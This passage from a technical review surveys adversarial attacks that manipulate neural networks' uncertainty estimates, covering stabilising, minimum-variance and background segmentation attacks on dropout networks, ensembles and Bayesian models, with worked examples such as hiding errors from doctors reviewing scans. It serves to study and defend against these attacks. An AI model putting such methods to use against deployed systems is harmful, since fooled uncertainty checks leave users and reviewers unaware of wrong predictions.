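The two attacks do harm under different conditions. Suppose the program reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. It refers the 100 scans with uncertainty above a threshold to doctors, including 40 of the wrong ones. If an attacker lowers every uncertainty value below the threshold, doctors no longer see those 40 errors, but the attack does no harm on the scans that the program got right. If the attacker instead raises every value above the threshold, doctors receive 900 extra scans, which is the same amount of work even if all the program's answers are right.

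*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested attacks that raise or lower a Bayesian network's uncertainty and found it harder to lower the uncertainty on unfamiliar images than to raise uncertainty. An attacker can also try to change the estimate without choosing a direction. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains networks that output an amount of evidence for each class, and its attacker looks for the perturbation that distorts this evidence the most.

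Ledda and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that over-confidence and under-confidence attacks are the building blocks of all the others. The lowest and highest uncertainty that an attacker can produce for one input are the ends of its uncertainty span:

$$\text{span}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} U(x+\delta) \;-\; \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} U(x+\delta).$$

A random confidence attack, for example, aims for a value between the two ends of the span, so it can change the estimate only slightly if the span is narrow. Ledda and colleagues compute the span for the entropy of a single network's output, but a narrow span for that estimator does not guarantee a narrow one for the mutual information of an ensemble.

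### What the attacker knows and what must stay the same

Some attacks, including ACE and the maximum miscalibration attack, require the true label. Ledda and colleagues point out that Zeng and colleagues' attack also needs a kind of label, because the attacker must know which inputs are OOD. An attacker without either kind of label can still push the uncertainty of every input in the same direction, as in both medical examples.

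Some attacks must also keep the network's answer the same, usually so that a user will not notice them. If $\hat y$ is the original answer and $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the attacker adds the constraint

$$f_{\hat y}(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta) \quad \text{for every class } c .$$

| | Answer must stay the same | Answer may change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the true label | ACE, maximum miscalibration attack | An attack that causes an error and lowers uncertainty to avoid detection |
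| Attacker does not know it | Obadinma and colleagues' over-confidence and under-confidence attacks | The general problem of Ledda and colleagues |

How much an attacker is limited by having to keep the answer unchanged depends on the estimator. With two classes, total uncertainty is highest when the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which is on the boundary between the classes. An under-confidence attack can therefore get arbitrarily close to the maximum without changing the answer. But Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, found that the variance of MC dropout, an epistemic estimate, can peak some way beyond the boundary between two classes. To reach such a peak, the attacker has to let the answer change.

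### The missing ground truth

An attack on a predicted label succeeds if the new label is wrong, which can be checked against a labelled test set, but no test set lists the correct uncertainty for each image. *Position* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, raises the same problem with current evaluations, which assume that high uncertainty should go with low correctness. Researchers also disagree on how to judge whether free-text answers are correct. Some count an answer as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, and others ask a second language model to judge.

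Ideally, a prediction with higher uncertainty is more likely to be wrong. Ledda and colleagues call an uncertainty measure more "correct" the stronger this correlation is. An attack succeeds if it breaks the correlation.

Anyone with labelled data can apply this criterion, but it can miss successful attacks. For example, an attack that halves every uncertainty value leaves the correlation unchanged but can bring the uncertainty of wrong answers below a fixed threshold. An evaluator therefore also has to check which inputs cross the threshold.

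The criterion also tests total uncertainty more than epistemic uncertainty, since a model makes errors on noisy inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) that the best score for deciding which inputs to reject is the model's expected loss, which is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. A correlation between total uncertainty and error would therefore not reveal an attack that changed networks from contradicting each other to each being undecided.

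### Whether a rise or a fall is an error

Without a list of correct values, one can still ask whether an attack has moved an estimate in a direction that the truth could not have taken. The answer seems to differ between the two kinds of uncertainty:

1. Aleatoric uncertainty has a target, the randomness of the true label distribution for the input.
2. A change too small to see barely alters that distribution.
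3. Therefore, a large shift in the aleatoric estimate, up or down, is an error.
4. Epistemic uncertainty has no such target, because it depends on the model and its training data as well as on the input.
5. A perturbed input may lie outside the training distribution, where a model should be more uncertain.
6. Therefore, a rise in the epistemic estimate may be correct, but a fall is an error.

The claim about the aleatoric target follows *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025). That adversarial inputs lie outside the training distribution is a common hypothesis. The rest of the argument and the calculations below that test it are original to this report, not published results.

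**The aleatoric target.** For some datasets, researchers can approximate the true label distribution by asking many people to label the same image. Paplhám and colleagues use CIFAR-10H for this, a set of repeated human labels for CIFAR-10 photographs. If 8 of 10 people label a blurred photograph as a cat and 2 label it as a dog, the target is the entropy of (0.8, 0.2), about 0.72 bits. The target depends on which features describe the input, as the house sales example showed, but an attack does not change which features the model receives.

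An invisible perturbation should not change the labels that human annotators give an image, because they would see the same picture. But when the label is a physical quantity, even a slight change in the input can change the correct answer, as Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021) point out in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*. For example, moving an atom slightly changes the forces on it.

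**The conclusion about aleatoric estimates.** A large shift does prove that something is wrong, but the error may be in the estimate from before the attack. Let the true aleatoric uncertainty change by at most $\eta$ and let the attack shift the estimate by $\Delta$. The errors before and after the attack then differ by at least $|\Delta| - \eta$, so

$$\text{the larger of the two errors} \;\ge\; \frac{|\Delta| - \eta}{2}.$$

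Suppose an attack lowers an estimate from 0.8 to 0.2 bits while the true value stays the same. At least one of the two estimates must be off by 0.3 bits or more. If the true value is 0.2 bits, the estimate after the attack is correct.

Jiménez and colleagues point out that when a regression network learns both a mean and a variance, the learned variance includes the network's systematic error as well as the noise. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the learned variance is about 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26. They trained a deep ensemble on artificial data with almost no noise in one region, where the curve was also hard to learn. There, the ensemble's predictions were systematically wrong, its aleatoric estimate was too high and its epistemic estimate stayed low. An attacker who lowered the aleatoric estimate in that region would bring it closer to the true noise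 level, but would also remove the user's only warning that the predictions were bad.

**The missing epistemic target.** This premise is too strong as it stands. Paplhám and colleagues define a target called the regret, the extra loss that a model suffers on an input compared with the best possible predictor. If $p^*$ is the true label distribution and $q$ is the model's prediction, the regret under the usual logarithmic loss is

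$$E^*(x) = \sum_k p^*_k \log_2 \frac{p^*_k}{q_k}.$$

For a Bayesian model, the mutual information is the expected regret under the model's own posterior. Most datasets have one label per image, which isn't enough to compute the actual regret, but repeated human labels make an approximation possible.

Regret is only one quantity that an uncertainty estimate might be meant to measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds several conflicting definitions in use, including how much unlimited new data would reduce a prediction's entropy. For OOD detection, the ideal score compares how common an input is in unfamiliar data with how common it is in training data, and does not depend on the model's loss. Paplhám and colleagues scored fourteen methods on several such tasks and found that some ranked at the top on one task and at the bottom on another. An attack could therefore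 make an estimate useless for OOD detection but leave it useful as an estimate of regret, or the reverse.

The regret that an epistemic estimate targets can change a lot when the input barely changes. If annotators are split 0.9 to 0.1 between cat and dog and the model predicts exactly that, its regret is 0. If a small perturbation changes the prediction to (0.1, 0.9) while the annotators' split stays the same, the regret rises to about 2.5 bits. A good epistemic estimate should also rise sharply. Mutual information cannot fully reflect this increase because it is at most 1 bit with two classes.

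A changed prediction is enough for the regret calculation to justify a rise in the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the perturbed input is unusual. The hypothesis that perturbed inputs leave the training distribution is still relevant to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where a pattern of pixel changes that never occurs in natural photographs could make an image unfamiliar even if the model's prediction stays correct.

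In practice, uncertainty estimates often fail to rise when they should. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 16 datasets. On most of these, ordinary attacks on CLIP's answers lowered the entropy of its predictions, so the model became more certain when the attacks made it wrong.

When an attack raises an epistemic estimate, the rise can be correct. A fall is usually an error, but there are at least two exceptions. One is when the attack improves the prediction. Suppose every annotator sees a cat and an over-confidence attack moves the model's prediction from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.99, 0.01). The regret falls from 0.32 to about 0.01 bits, so the epistemic estimate should fall too. If the annotators are instead split 0.8 to 0.2, the same fall in the estimate is an error, because the attack raises the regret from 0 to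 0.62 bits while the mutual information can be no higher than 0.08 bits.

The other exception is an input that was unusual to begin with. Tuna and colleagues suggest that minimising the uncertainty of an adversarial image might move it back towards the natural images it came from. If it does, the lower estimate is correct because the input has become less unusual.

A hospital might object that none of this matters much, and it would be right about the harm. In the example of the 1,000 scans, the attacker sends doctors 900 extra scans, 890 of which they don't need to see because the program's answers are right. Doctors would receive the same 900 scans if the perturbations really had made the program unreliable. Because the harm to availability does not depend on whether the doubt is justified, an under-confidence attack is still an attack on the system even when the estimator has worked as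 it should.

The hospital would still need to know whether the doubt was justified before trying to fix the problem. If it was unjustified, a more stable estimator would cut the referrals. If the perturbations had made the answers unreliable, a more stable estimator would pass 900 doubtful answers as safe, and the hospital would need a more robust classifier or better control over who can alter the scans. To distinguish these cases, an experiment would have to measure the regret, or at least the error rate, on the perturbed inputs as well as the rise in the epistemic estimate.

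### Uncertainty as a tool

Several papers combine adversarial perturbations with uncertainty for purposes other than attacking the uncertainty estimate. Some use uncertainty to cause wrong answers, one uses perturbations to measure uncertainty, and others use them to find useful training data.

Tuna and colleagues want the network to misclassify. Their attack has the form of FGSM, with the predictive variance $U$ of 50 dropout runs in place of the loss:

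$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x U(x)\big).$$

They reason that networks make more errors where their epistemic uncertainty is high. They also tested versions with several small steps and a hybrid that adds a step along the loss gradient to each step along the variance gradient. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack turned into errors.

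| Attack | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, loss | 46.8% | 59.3% | 72.4% |
| One step, variance | 47.3% | 62.9% | 71.5% |
| Several steps, loss | 82.6% | 83.0% | 89.4% |
| Several steps, variance | 76.1% | 84.8% | 86.8% |
| Variance up, then down after the answer changes | 65.4% | 71.7% | 83.0% |
| Several steps, hybrid | 85.1% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

An attack that uses only the variance is about as effective as one that uses the loss, and the hybrid of the two is the most effective. The hybrid may do better partly because it takes longer steps. On one digit, the two gradients had the same sign at 693 of 784 pixels, and a hybrid step moves twice as far at such pixels. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.2/255 is only a fifth of the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record, so saving the image in that format would erase the perturbation.

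Most of these attacks leave the network uncertain, because they increase the variance and stop once the predicted class changes. A system that rejects uncertain inputs might catch them. The version that reduces the variance after causing the error comes closer to an attack on the estimate, but it succeeds less often because the variance can peak beyond the class boundary. If an image has crossed the boundary but not the peak, reducing the variance moves it back towards its original class.

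Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021), in *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, use mutual information to choose which pixels to alter. A second network proposes a mask $\omega$ that marks some pixels with 1 and the others with 0, and the attack changes only the marked ones. It looks for a mask that maximises

$$\underbrace{U_e(\omega \odot x)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\max_{x'} L_{\text{adv}}(x', y)}_{\text{classification loss}} - \underbrace{\lambda \|\omega\|_1}_{\text{penalty on mask size}},$$

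where $\omega \odot x$ is the image with the unmarked pixels set to zero and $x'$ is the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack and its masked version both reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 92.2% to 0. The ordinary attack changed 87% of the pixel values and the masked one 55%. Against a Bayesian network, the shares were 99% and 63%, and accuracy fell to 0 and 0.13%. The objective contains the mutual information of the masked original image but not that of the attacked image. Nothing in it controls the uncertainty that the network reports after the attack.

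Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, use perturbations to measure uncertainty. Their method, for networks with two classes, assigns every test input to class 0 and computes the gradient of the loss $J$ once. It then moves the input back and forth along the gradient's sign:

$$x_i = x + \varepsilon_i \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, 0)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_i \in \{-\varepsilon_{\max}, \dots, 0, \dots, \varepsilon_{\max}\}.$$

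The network classifies each version, and the mutual information formula turns the outputs into an uncertainty score. If the input is near the decision boundary, the outputs switch between classes and the score is high. On Bitcoin transactions, some of them illegal, the score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.80, while MC dropout, DUQ and DUE reached at most 0.75. On Ethereum accounts its AUROC was 0.88, again the highest of the four.

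The method also flags more correct answers as uncertain, which Alarab and Prakoonwit accept because a person can check those cases. Its mutual information differs from the usual kind because the input varies while the network's weights stay fixed, so it measures how close the input is to the class boundary. If the network is confidently wrong about an input far from any boundary, the mutual information would still be low.

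Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues work with networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. These networks replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations, but they can fail badly on arrangements unlike their training data. To find such arrangements, the researchers move the atoms so as to maximise

$$p(X_\delta)\,\sigma_F^2(X_\delta), \qquad p(X_\delta) \propto e^{-\bar E(X_\delta)/kT},$$

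where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the forces predicted by an ensemble, $\bar E$ is the average predicted energy, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. The factor $p$ takes the place of a perturbation budget. It favours arrangements with low energy, which the atoms could plausibly reach, over ones where the molecule has flown apart. The researchers then run the slow calculation on the arrangements they find, add the results to the training data and train the ensemble again.

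For ammonia, 83% of simulations with the third round of networks were stable, compared with 63% for networks trained on random distortions. A harder test used organic molecules inside zeolites, which are porous minerals. Adding 543 arrangements found by the attack to the training data left 3% of simulations unstable, compared with 8% after adding 4,879 arrangements from ordinary simulations.

This has the form of an under-confidence attack, but the researchers want the uncertainty to rise only where the networks need more data. They can check this afterwards because the slow calculation gives the correct forces for every arrangement. Image classification has no comparable way to label a perturbed input automatically.

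*Learning a reactive potential for silica-water through uncertainty attribution* used the same search with an ensemble of three networks in its early rounds. The training data consisted of small clusters of molecules, and the search could not turn a simulated liquid or solid into new clusters. For liquids and solids, the researchers instead calculated how much each atom contributed to the uncertainty in the forces.

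## Attacks on the disagreement of dropout networks and ensembles

MC dropout and deep ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks. To lower the estimate, an attacker has to find one perturbation that makes all the networks agree. Ledda and colleagues built three such attacks in 2023 and compared them on both methods. Earlier attacks had lowered dropout variance to get a wrong label past a detector, but these sought agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. Deep ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than MC dropout, but they were easier to attack.

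### Three ways to make networks agree

Let $f_1(x), \dots, f_S(x)$ be the probability vectors that $S$ dropout runs or ensemble members produce for an input $x$, and let $\bar f(x)$ be their average. The minimum variance attack searches within the perturbation budget for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$V(x+\delta) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\|f_s(x+\delta)\|_2^2 \;-\; \|\bar f(x+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

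$V$ is the predictive variance, summed over the classes instead of averaged. It is 0 whenever all the networks output the same probabilities, even if no class has a high probability, so the attack can remove epistemic uncertainty without reducing total uncertainty.

In practice, Ledda and colleagues minimise the logarithm of $V$ because it gave better results. In exact arithmetic this should make no difference to PGD, because taking the logarithm multiplies the gradient by a positive number and PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The gain probably comes from avoiding values so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

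The other two attacks push the averaged prediction towards a single class $c$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log \bar f_c(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

In the auto-target attack, $c$ is the most likely incorrect class, so the attacker needs the true label and tries to change the prediction. In the stabilising attack, $c$ is the class that the networks already predict, so the attacker needs no label and the prediction stays the same.

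Neither objective contains the variance, but both lower it, because an average of probabilities can be close to 1 only if nearly all of them are. Numbers between 0 and 1 with average $m$ have a variance of at most $m(1-m)$. Adding this up over the classes gives

$$V \;\le\; 1 - \sum_k \bar f_k^{\,2} \;\le\; 1 - \bar f_c^{\,2}.$$

If the averaged probability of class $c$ reaches 0.99, the variance cannot exceed 0.02, and with ten classes the total uncertainty cannot exceed 0.11 bits. A successful stabilising or auto-target attack therefore removes both kinds of uncertainty.

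### Why each step needs several networks

A single network has a variance of 0 for every input, so it gives the minimum variance attack no direction to follow. With several networks, the gradient is

$$\nabla V = \frac{2}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} J_s^{\top}\,(f_s - \bar f),$$

where $J_s$ contains the derivatives of network $s$'s probabilities with respect to the pixels. The further a network's prediction lies from the average, the more it contributes.

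With MC dropout, running the stabilising attack on a single network would produce a perturbation that suits only one pattern of switched-off units, and the next run uses a different pattern. Ledda and colleagues therefore averaged over 30 dropout runs at every step and measured the uncertainty afterwards over 100 runs.

If the attacker averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, a network that is almost certain of another class hardly influences the attack, although it is the one the attacker most needs to change. With two classes, a network that gives class $c$ the probability $p$ affects the gradient in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at both $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$ but only about 0.001 at $p = 0.001$. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would avoid this problem, since each network would then affect the gradient in proportion to $1-p$.

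### Crossing the decision boundary

Ledda and colleagues describe two stages in the auto-target attack. The variance between the networks' predictions grows while the answer is changing from right to wrong, and falls only once the target class has overtaken the others.

A small example shows how much of a disadvantage this detour can be. Suppose four networks choose between two classes, and define a network's margin as the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. Let the four margins be $m-3$, $m-1$, $m+1$ and $m+3$, and let the attack change only their average, $m$.

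| Average margin $m$ | Averaged probability of the right class | Variance $V$ | Total uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.0008 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.081 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.258 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.16 | 0.081 | 0.63 |
| −6 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.10 |

For an image that starts at a margin of 3, a stabilising attack that adds 3 reduces the variance from 0.081 to 0.0008. An auto-target attack that moves the margin by 3 in the other direction ends on the decision boundary, where the variance has tripled. It has to move the margin by 9 to reduce the variance to 0.0008. In real networks the margins do not all shift together, and the variance need not peak exactly on the boundary, as Tuna and colleagues found for dropout variance.

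The peak in uncertainty near the decision boundary also affects which perturbation the attacker should keep. PGD visits a new point at every step, and an ordinary attack on the label saves a point as soon as the network misclassifies it. With a small budget, this attack returns an image just past the boundary, where uncertainty is near its peak. Ledda and colleagues compared this rule with one that always saves the point with the lowest uncertainty. Uncertainty rose at small budgets before falling under the first rule, but fell steadily as the budget grew under the second. They conclude that an attacker trying to lower uncertainty should prefer a correctly classified image to a misclassified one with higher uncertainty.

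Uncertainty may rise under a standard label attack only because the attack stopped at the decision boundary. An evaluator who sees the rise could therefore wrongly conclude that the estimate is robust.

### Results on familiar images

Ledda and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10. At each size they trained three networks with dropout after every convolutional and linear layer, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and five ordinary networks to form an ensemble. They also added dropout to an ordinary network after training, which avoids retraining. The budget $\varepsilon$ ranged from 1/255 to 8/255, or one to eight intensity levels in an 8-bit image. Each attack took 150 PGD steps of 0.002, enough to cross the largest budget several times.

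At 8/255, all the attacks easily reduced the ensemble's variance to around $10^{-6}$. The variance of a network trained with dropout started at a comparable level but stayed around $10^{-4}$. Dropout added after training gave a higher initial variance, which the attacks had more difficulty reducing to zero.

The stabilising attack was the most effective on both forms of dropout, for both variance and entropy. The minimum variance attack worked better on dropout added after training than on dropout built in from the start, and the reverse was true of the auto-target attack. The auto-target attack became more effective as the budget grew, but on dropout added after training it still did not match the stabilising attack at 8/255.

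Oddly, the stabilising attack lowered the variance further than an attack designed to minimise it. Both attacks had the same budget, so the minimum variance attack could have returned the same images, but it evidently did not find the minimum of its objective. One likely reason is that its gradient depends on small differences between the networks. As these shrink, random variation between dropout runs makes up more of the gradient, whereas the stabilising attack pushes every network towards the same class throughout. A better optimiser might therefore reduce the variance below all the reported values.

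Neither the stabilising attack nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy. This is almost guaranteed for the stabilising attack, because it reinforces the answer the networks already give.

The entropy in these results measures total uncertainty, although Ledda and colleagues call it aleatoric. A fall in entropy therefore does not by itself show that aleatoric uncertainty fell. The distinction matters little for the stabilising attack, which brings total uncertainty, and therefore its aleatoric part, close to zero. Under the minimum variance attack, total uncertainty approaches its aleatoric part as the networks come to agree, but at small budgets it still includes some of their disagreement.

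### Results on unfamiliar images

To test OOD detection, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen. They perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images and drew accuracy–rejection curves. Since every answer on a CIFAR-100 image is wrong, a system that classifies all 600 CIFAR-10 images correctly starts at 40% accuracy. If it rates every CIFAR-100 image as more uncertain than every CIFAR-10 image, rejecting the 900 most uncertain images raises accuracy to 100%. If the ranking is reversed, rejecting the 600 most uncertain images lowers accuracy to 0%.

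Without an attack, MC dropout and the ensembles detected the unfamiliar images adequately. As the attack budget grew, their curves got worse, until both methods rejected CIFAR-10 images before CIFAR-100 ones. On networks trained with dropout, the minimum variance attack did less damage than the stabilising attack. Ledda and colleagues conclude, mainly from these experiments, that MC dropout was the most robust of the methods they tested. They also tested DUQ, the single-network method based on distances to class centres.

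The reversal depends partly on which images the attacker can change. Here the perturbed unfamiliar images were ranked against untouched familiar ones, so the attacker had to know which images were unfamiliar. If the attacker lowered the uncertainty of all 1,500 images, the ranking might be partly preserved. A system with a fixed uncertainty threshold would still fail because it would accept nearly every image.

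### Segmentation

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, so the uncertainty estimate is a map with one value per pixel. These maps usually show high uncertainty along the edges of objects. Ledda and colleagues attacked a pre-trained segmentation network on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with labelled objects. They added dropout at a rate of 0.1 after each block of four convolutions and ran 100 PGD steps, with 20 dropout runs per step and a perturbation budget of only 2/255.

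The minimum variance attack lowered the epistemic uncertainty overall but left much of it along the edges. Ledda and colleagues suggest that the network has to switch abruptly from one class to another there, which makes high uncertainty hard to avoid. They therefore designed an attack that removes the edges. For the set of pixels $\Omega$ and one target class $c$, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \log f_{\omega,c}(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

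where $f_{\omega,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $\omega$. The attacker chooses the class that already covers most of the image, usually the background, so that the fewest pixels have to change.

On the two example images in the paper, this attack lowered the variance and the entropy across the whole map. A version that aimed for a wrong label everywhere changed a large region but did not reduce uncertainty as much. Two images are too few to judge how reliably either attack works.

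Unlike the stabilising attack on a classifier, the background attack also makes the prediction wrong, because an object relabelled as background disappears from the segmentation map. In the tumour-outlining example, a doctor would see a scan with no tumour marked and no sign of uncertainty. The program could detect the attack by comparing the area it marked with what a doctor would expect, but not from its uncertainty map.

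### Why the ensembles came out weakest

Ensembles did worse than dropout in these experiments, although the attacker knew the weights of every network in both cases. Knowing the weights helps more against an ensemble because its five members are fixed, so the attacker can optimise against exactly the networks that will process the image. With dropout, the attacker does not know which units will be off in later runs.

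Ledda and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of more than five members would also be more robust, though it would need more computation. Larger ensembles did hold up better in Galil and El-Yaniv's attacks on the confidence score, but that result concerns the averaged prediction, not the variance. A direct test would perturb images to make five networks agree, then measure the variance on five others trained in the same way. If the second group still disagreed, the attack would be specific to the networks it was computed on. If the second group also agreed, adding members would help little.

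According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), the members of a deep ensemble differ only through randomness in training, such as their starting weights. They learn from the same data, so one perturbation may push them all in a similar direction. Dropout runs have even more in common because they share one set of weights, yet they kept more of their variance. Dropout's advantage may therefore come from the random noise it adds at every layer, which no perturbation can remove. This noise keeps the variance above zero, but the remaining variance is useful only if it is still higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

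The hundredfold gap between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$ also corresponds to a difference of only about 2.3 in the network's margin $m$. When a network is nearly certain, the probability of the other classes shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, and the variance roughly as $e^{-2m}$. Typical differences between the predicted probabilities would be around 0.001 for the ensemble and 0.01 for dropout. A system that used a threshold to catch uncertain images would probably accept both.

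An attacker without the weights could train a substitute ensemble, compute a perturbation on it, and hope that the perturbation transfers to the target. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that attacks built on several substitute models succeed more often against an unknown model than attacks built on one. Those attacks change the predicted label, however, and a perturbation that makes one unknown network wrong may not make five unknown networks agree. Ledda and colleagues did not test attacks without access to the weights or transfer between uncertainty methods, and left both to future work. On Bayesian regression models, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* found that attackers with partial knowledge sometimes did nearly as well as fully informed ones and sometimes failed completely.

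### Raising the uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues described under-confidence attacks in 2023 but did not implement them. In their 2024 paper, Ledda and colleagues supplied a loss that pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

They used it on single networks. Applied to the average of an ensemble, it would raise the total uncertainty but not necessarily the disagreement. An attacker who wants disagreement has to maximise the variance or the mutual information instead. If all the networks give the same prediction, every term $f_s - \bar f$ in the gradient of $V$ is zero, so the attacker has to begin from a random point near the image.

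In *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Manunza (2021) had already tried attacks that raise uncertainty. The attacks follow PGD but replace the loss with either the variance or the entropy of the averaged prediction. In the first experiments, on small dropout and Bayesian networks that classified MNIST digits, each attack step used ten sampled networks. Variance and entropy gave similar results, and Manunza continued with entropy alone.

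Manunza treats this entropy as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, although it contains both kinds.

On an artificial dataset with two classes, ordinary PGD moved points across the decision boundary and far into the other class. The entropy attack moved them only up to the boundary, because entropy is highest where the classes are equally likely. In *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022) use this property to argue that the attack's perturbations stay limited even when the budget is large. Manunza illustrates this with CIFAR-10 photographs after 1,000 steps and no limit on the perturbation. A person could still recognise the objects after the entropy attack, but could hardly recognise them after PGD.

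The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained dropout networks under both kinds of attack. The entropy attack used five sampled networks per step.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 94.3% |
| FGSM | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 10 restarts | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy, 50 steps and 10 restarts | 34.5% | 0% |

The CIFAR-10 result does not fit the explanation that points stop at the boundary, because a network completely undecided between ten classes would still be right about 10% of the time by chance. Manunza attributes the difference between the datasets to the low uncertainty of networks trained on MNIST, which makes the attack weaker there. The choice among restarts may also have contributed. PGD keeps the restart with the highest loss, and Manunza added restarts to the entropy attack in the same way. If the entropy attack also kept the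 restart with the highest loss, this final selection favoured wrong answers even though the attack's objective did not.

Manunza designed these attacks to create training images, so the thesis mostly reports accuracy and gives little information about how much uncertainty rose. Unexpectedly, a Bayesian network trained and tested on images from the variance attack had lower total uncertainty than a second network trained and tested on PGD images. But each network had adapted to the attack it trained on, so this does not show that PGD is better at raising uncertainty. Testing both attacks on the same finished network would be a fairer comparison.

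*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* extends an attack on the entropy of Bayesian networks to deep ensembles. The attacker treats the ensemble members as samples from a Bayesian posterior, so the method needs almost no change. The attack still targets total uncertainty.

The size of the ensemble limits how much disagreement any such attack can produce. $M$ networks disagree most when each is certain of a different class, which gives a mutual information of $\log_2 M$ bits if there are at least $M$ classes. For five networks the maximum is 2.3 bits, while the total uncertainty for ten classes can reach 3.3 bits. An attacker who drives the total to 3.3 bits must therefore add at least 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, even if they only wanted the networks to disagree.

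## Attacks on the predictive distribution of a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model predicts with its posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all plausible parameters. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes two ways to attack this distribution. A point attack moves one average computed from it, such as a predicted price, to a value chosen by the attacker. A distribution attack moves the whole distribution towards a chosen target, such as the original distribution with four times the variance. Both attacks work for regression and classification and don't need the true label.

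### Moving an expectation

Let $g(x', y)$ be the quantity the attacker cares about, for a perturbed input $x'$ and an outcome $y$. Its average under the posterior predictive distribution is $\mu(x')$, and the attacker wants it to equal $G^*$:

$$\min_{x'}\; J(x') = \|\mu(x') - G^*\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

If $g$ is $y$, the attack moves the predicted mean. In classification, $y$ can be a one-hot vector, and $\mu$ is then the averaged softmax output. Setting every entry of $G^*$ to $1/K$ gives an under-confidence attack. In regression, an attacker can change the variance by targeting the averages of $y$ and $y^2$ together.

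The gradient is

$$\nabla J = 2\,(\mu(x') - G^*)^{\top}\,\nabla\mu(x'), \qquad \nabla\mu(x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x'} g(x',y) + g(x',y)\,\nabla_{x'} \log p(y \mid x', w)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over parameters $w$ from the posterior and outcomes $y$ that those parameters predict. The second term is needed because changing the input also changes how likely each outcome is.

The attacker has to estimate both $\mu$ and $\nabla\mu$ from random samples and multiply them. If the attacker uses the same samples for both, their errors are correlated and the product is wrong on average. Suppose a model predicts $y = x'$ plus noise with variance 1, and the attacker wants a mean of 3. The true gradient is $2(x'-3)$. With $N$ shared samples, the estimate averages $2(x'-3) + 2x'/N$. For $N = 10$, this is zero at $x' \approx 2.73$, so the attack would settle there instead of at 3. Arce and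 colleagues therefore draw two independent sets of samples, which removes the extra term.

*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack of the same form on forecasting networks, which perturbs past share prices and electricity readings to change the average of a forecast. The paper compares two gradient estimates. One weights each outcome by the change in its log probability, as in the formula above. The other, called reparametrisation, writes each outcome as $y = \mu(x) + \eta\,\sigma(x)$, where the random number $\eta$ doesn't depend on the input, so the attacker can differentiate every sample directly. Reparametrisation is less noisy, and on share prices it succeeded in 16% more cases at a budget of 0.1. A budget of 0.016, which corresponds to changing one price by 1.6% or a hundred prices by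 0.16% each, was enough to cause trading losses.

Reparametrisation also works for the point attack on a linear model with Gaussian noise. Arce and colleagues generally use the noisier formula because it also covers categorical outcomes.

### Moving the whole distribution

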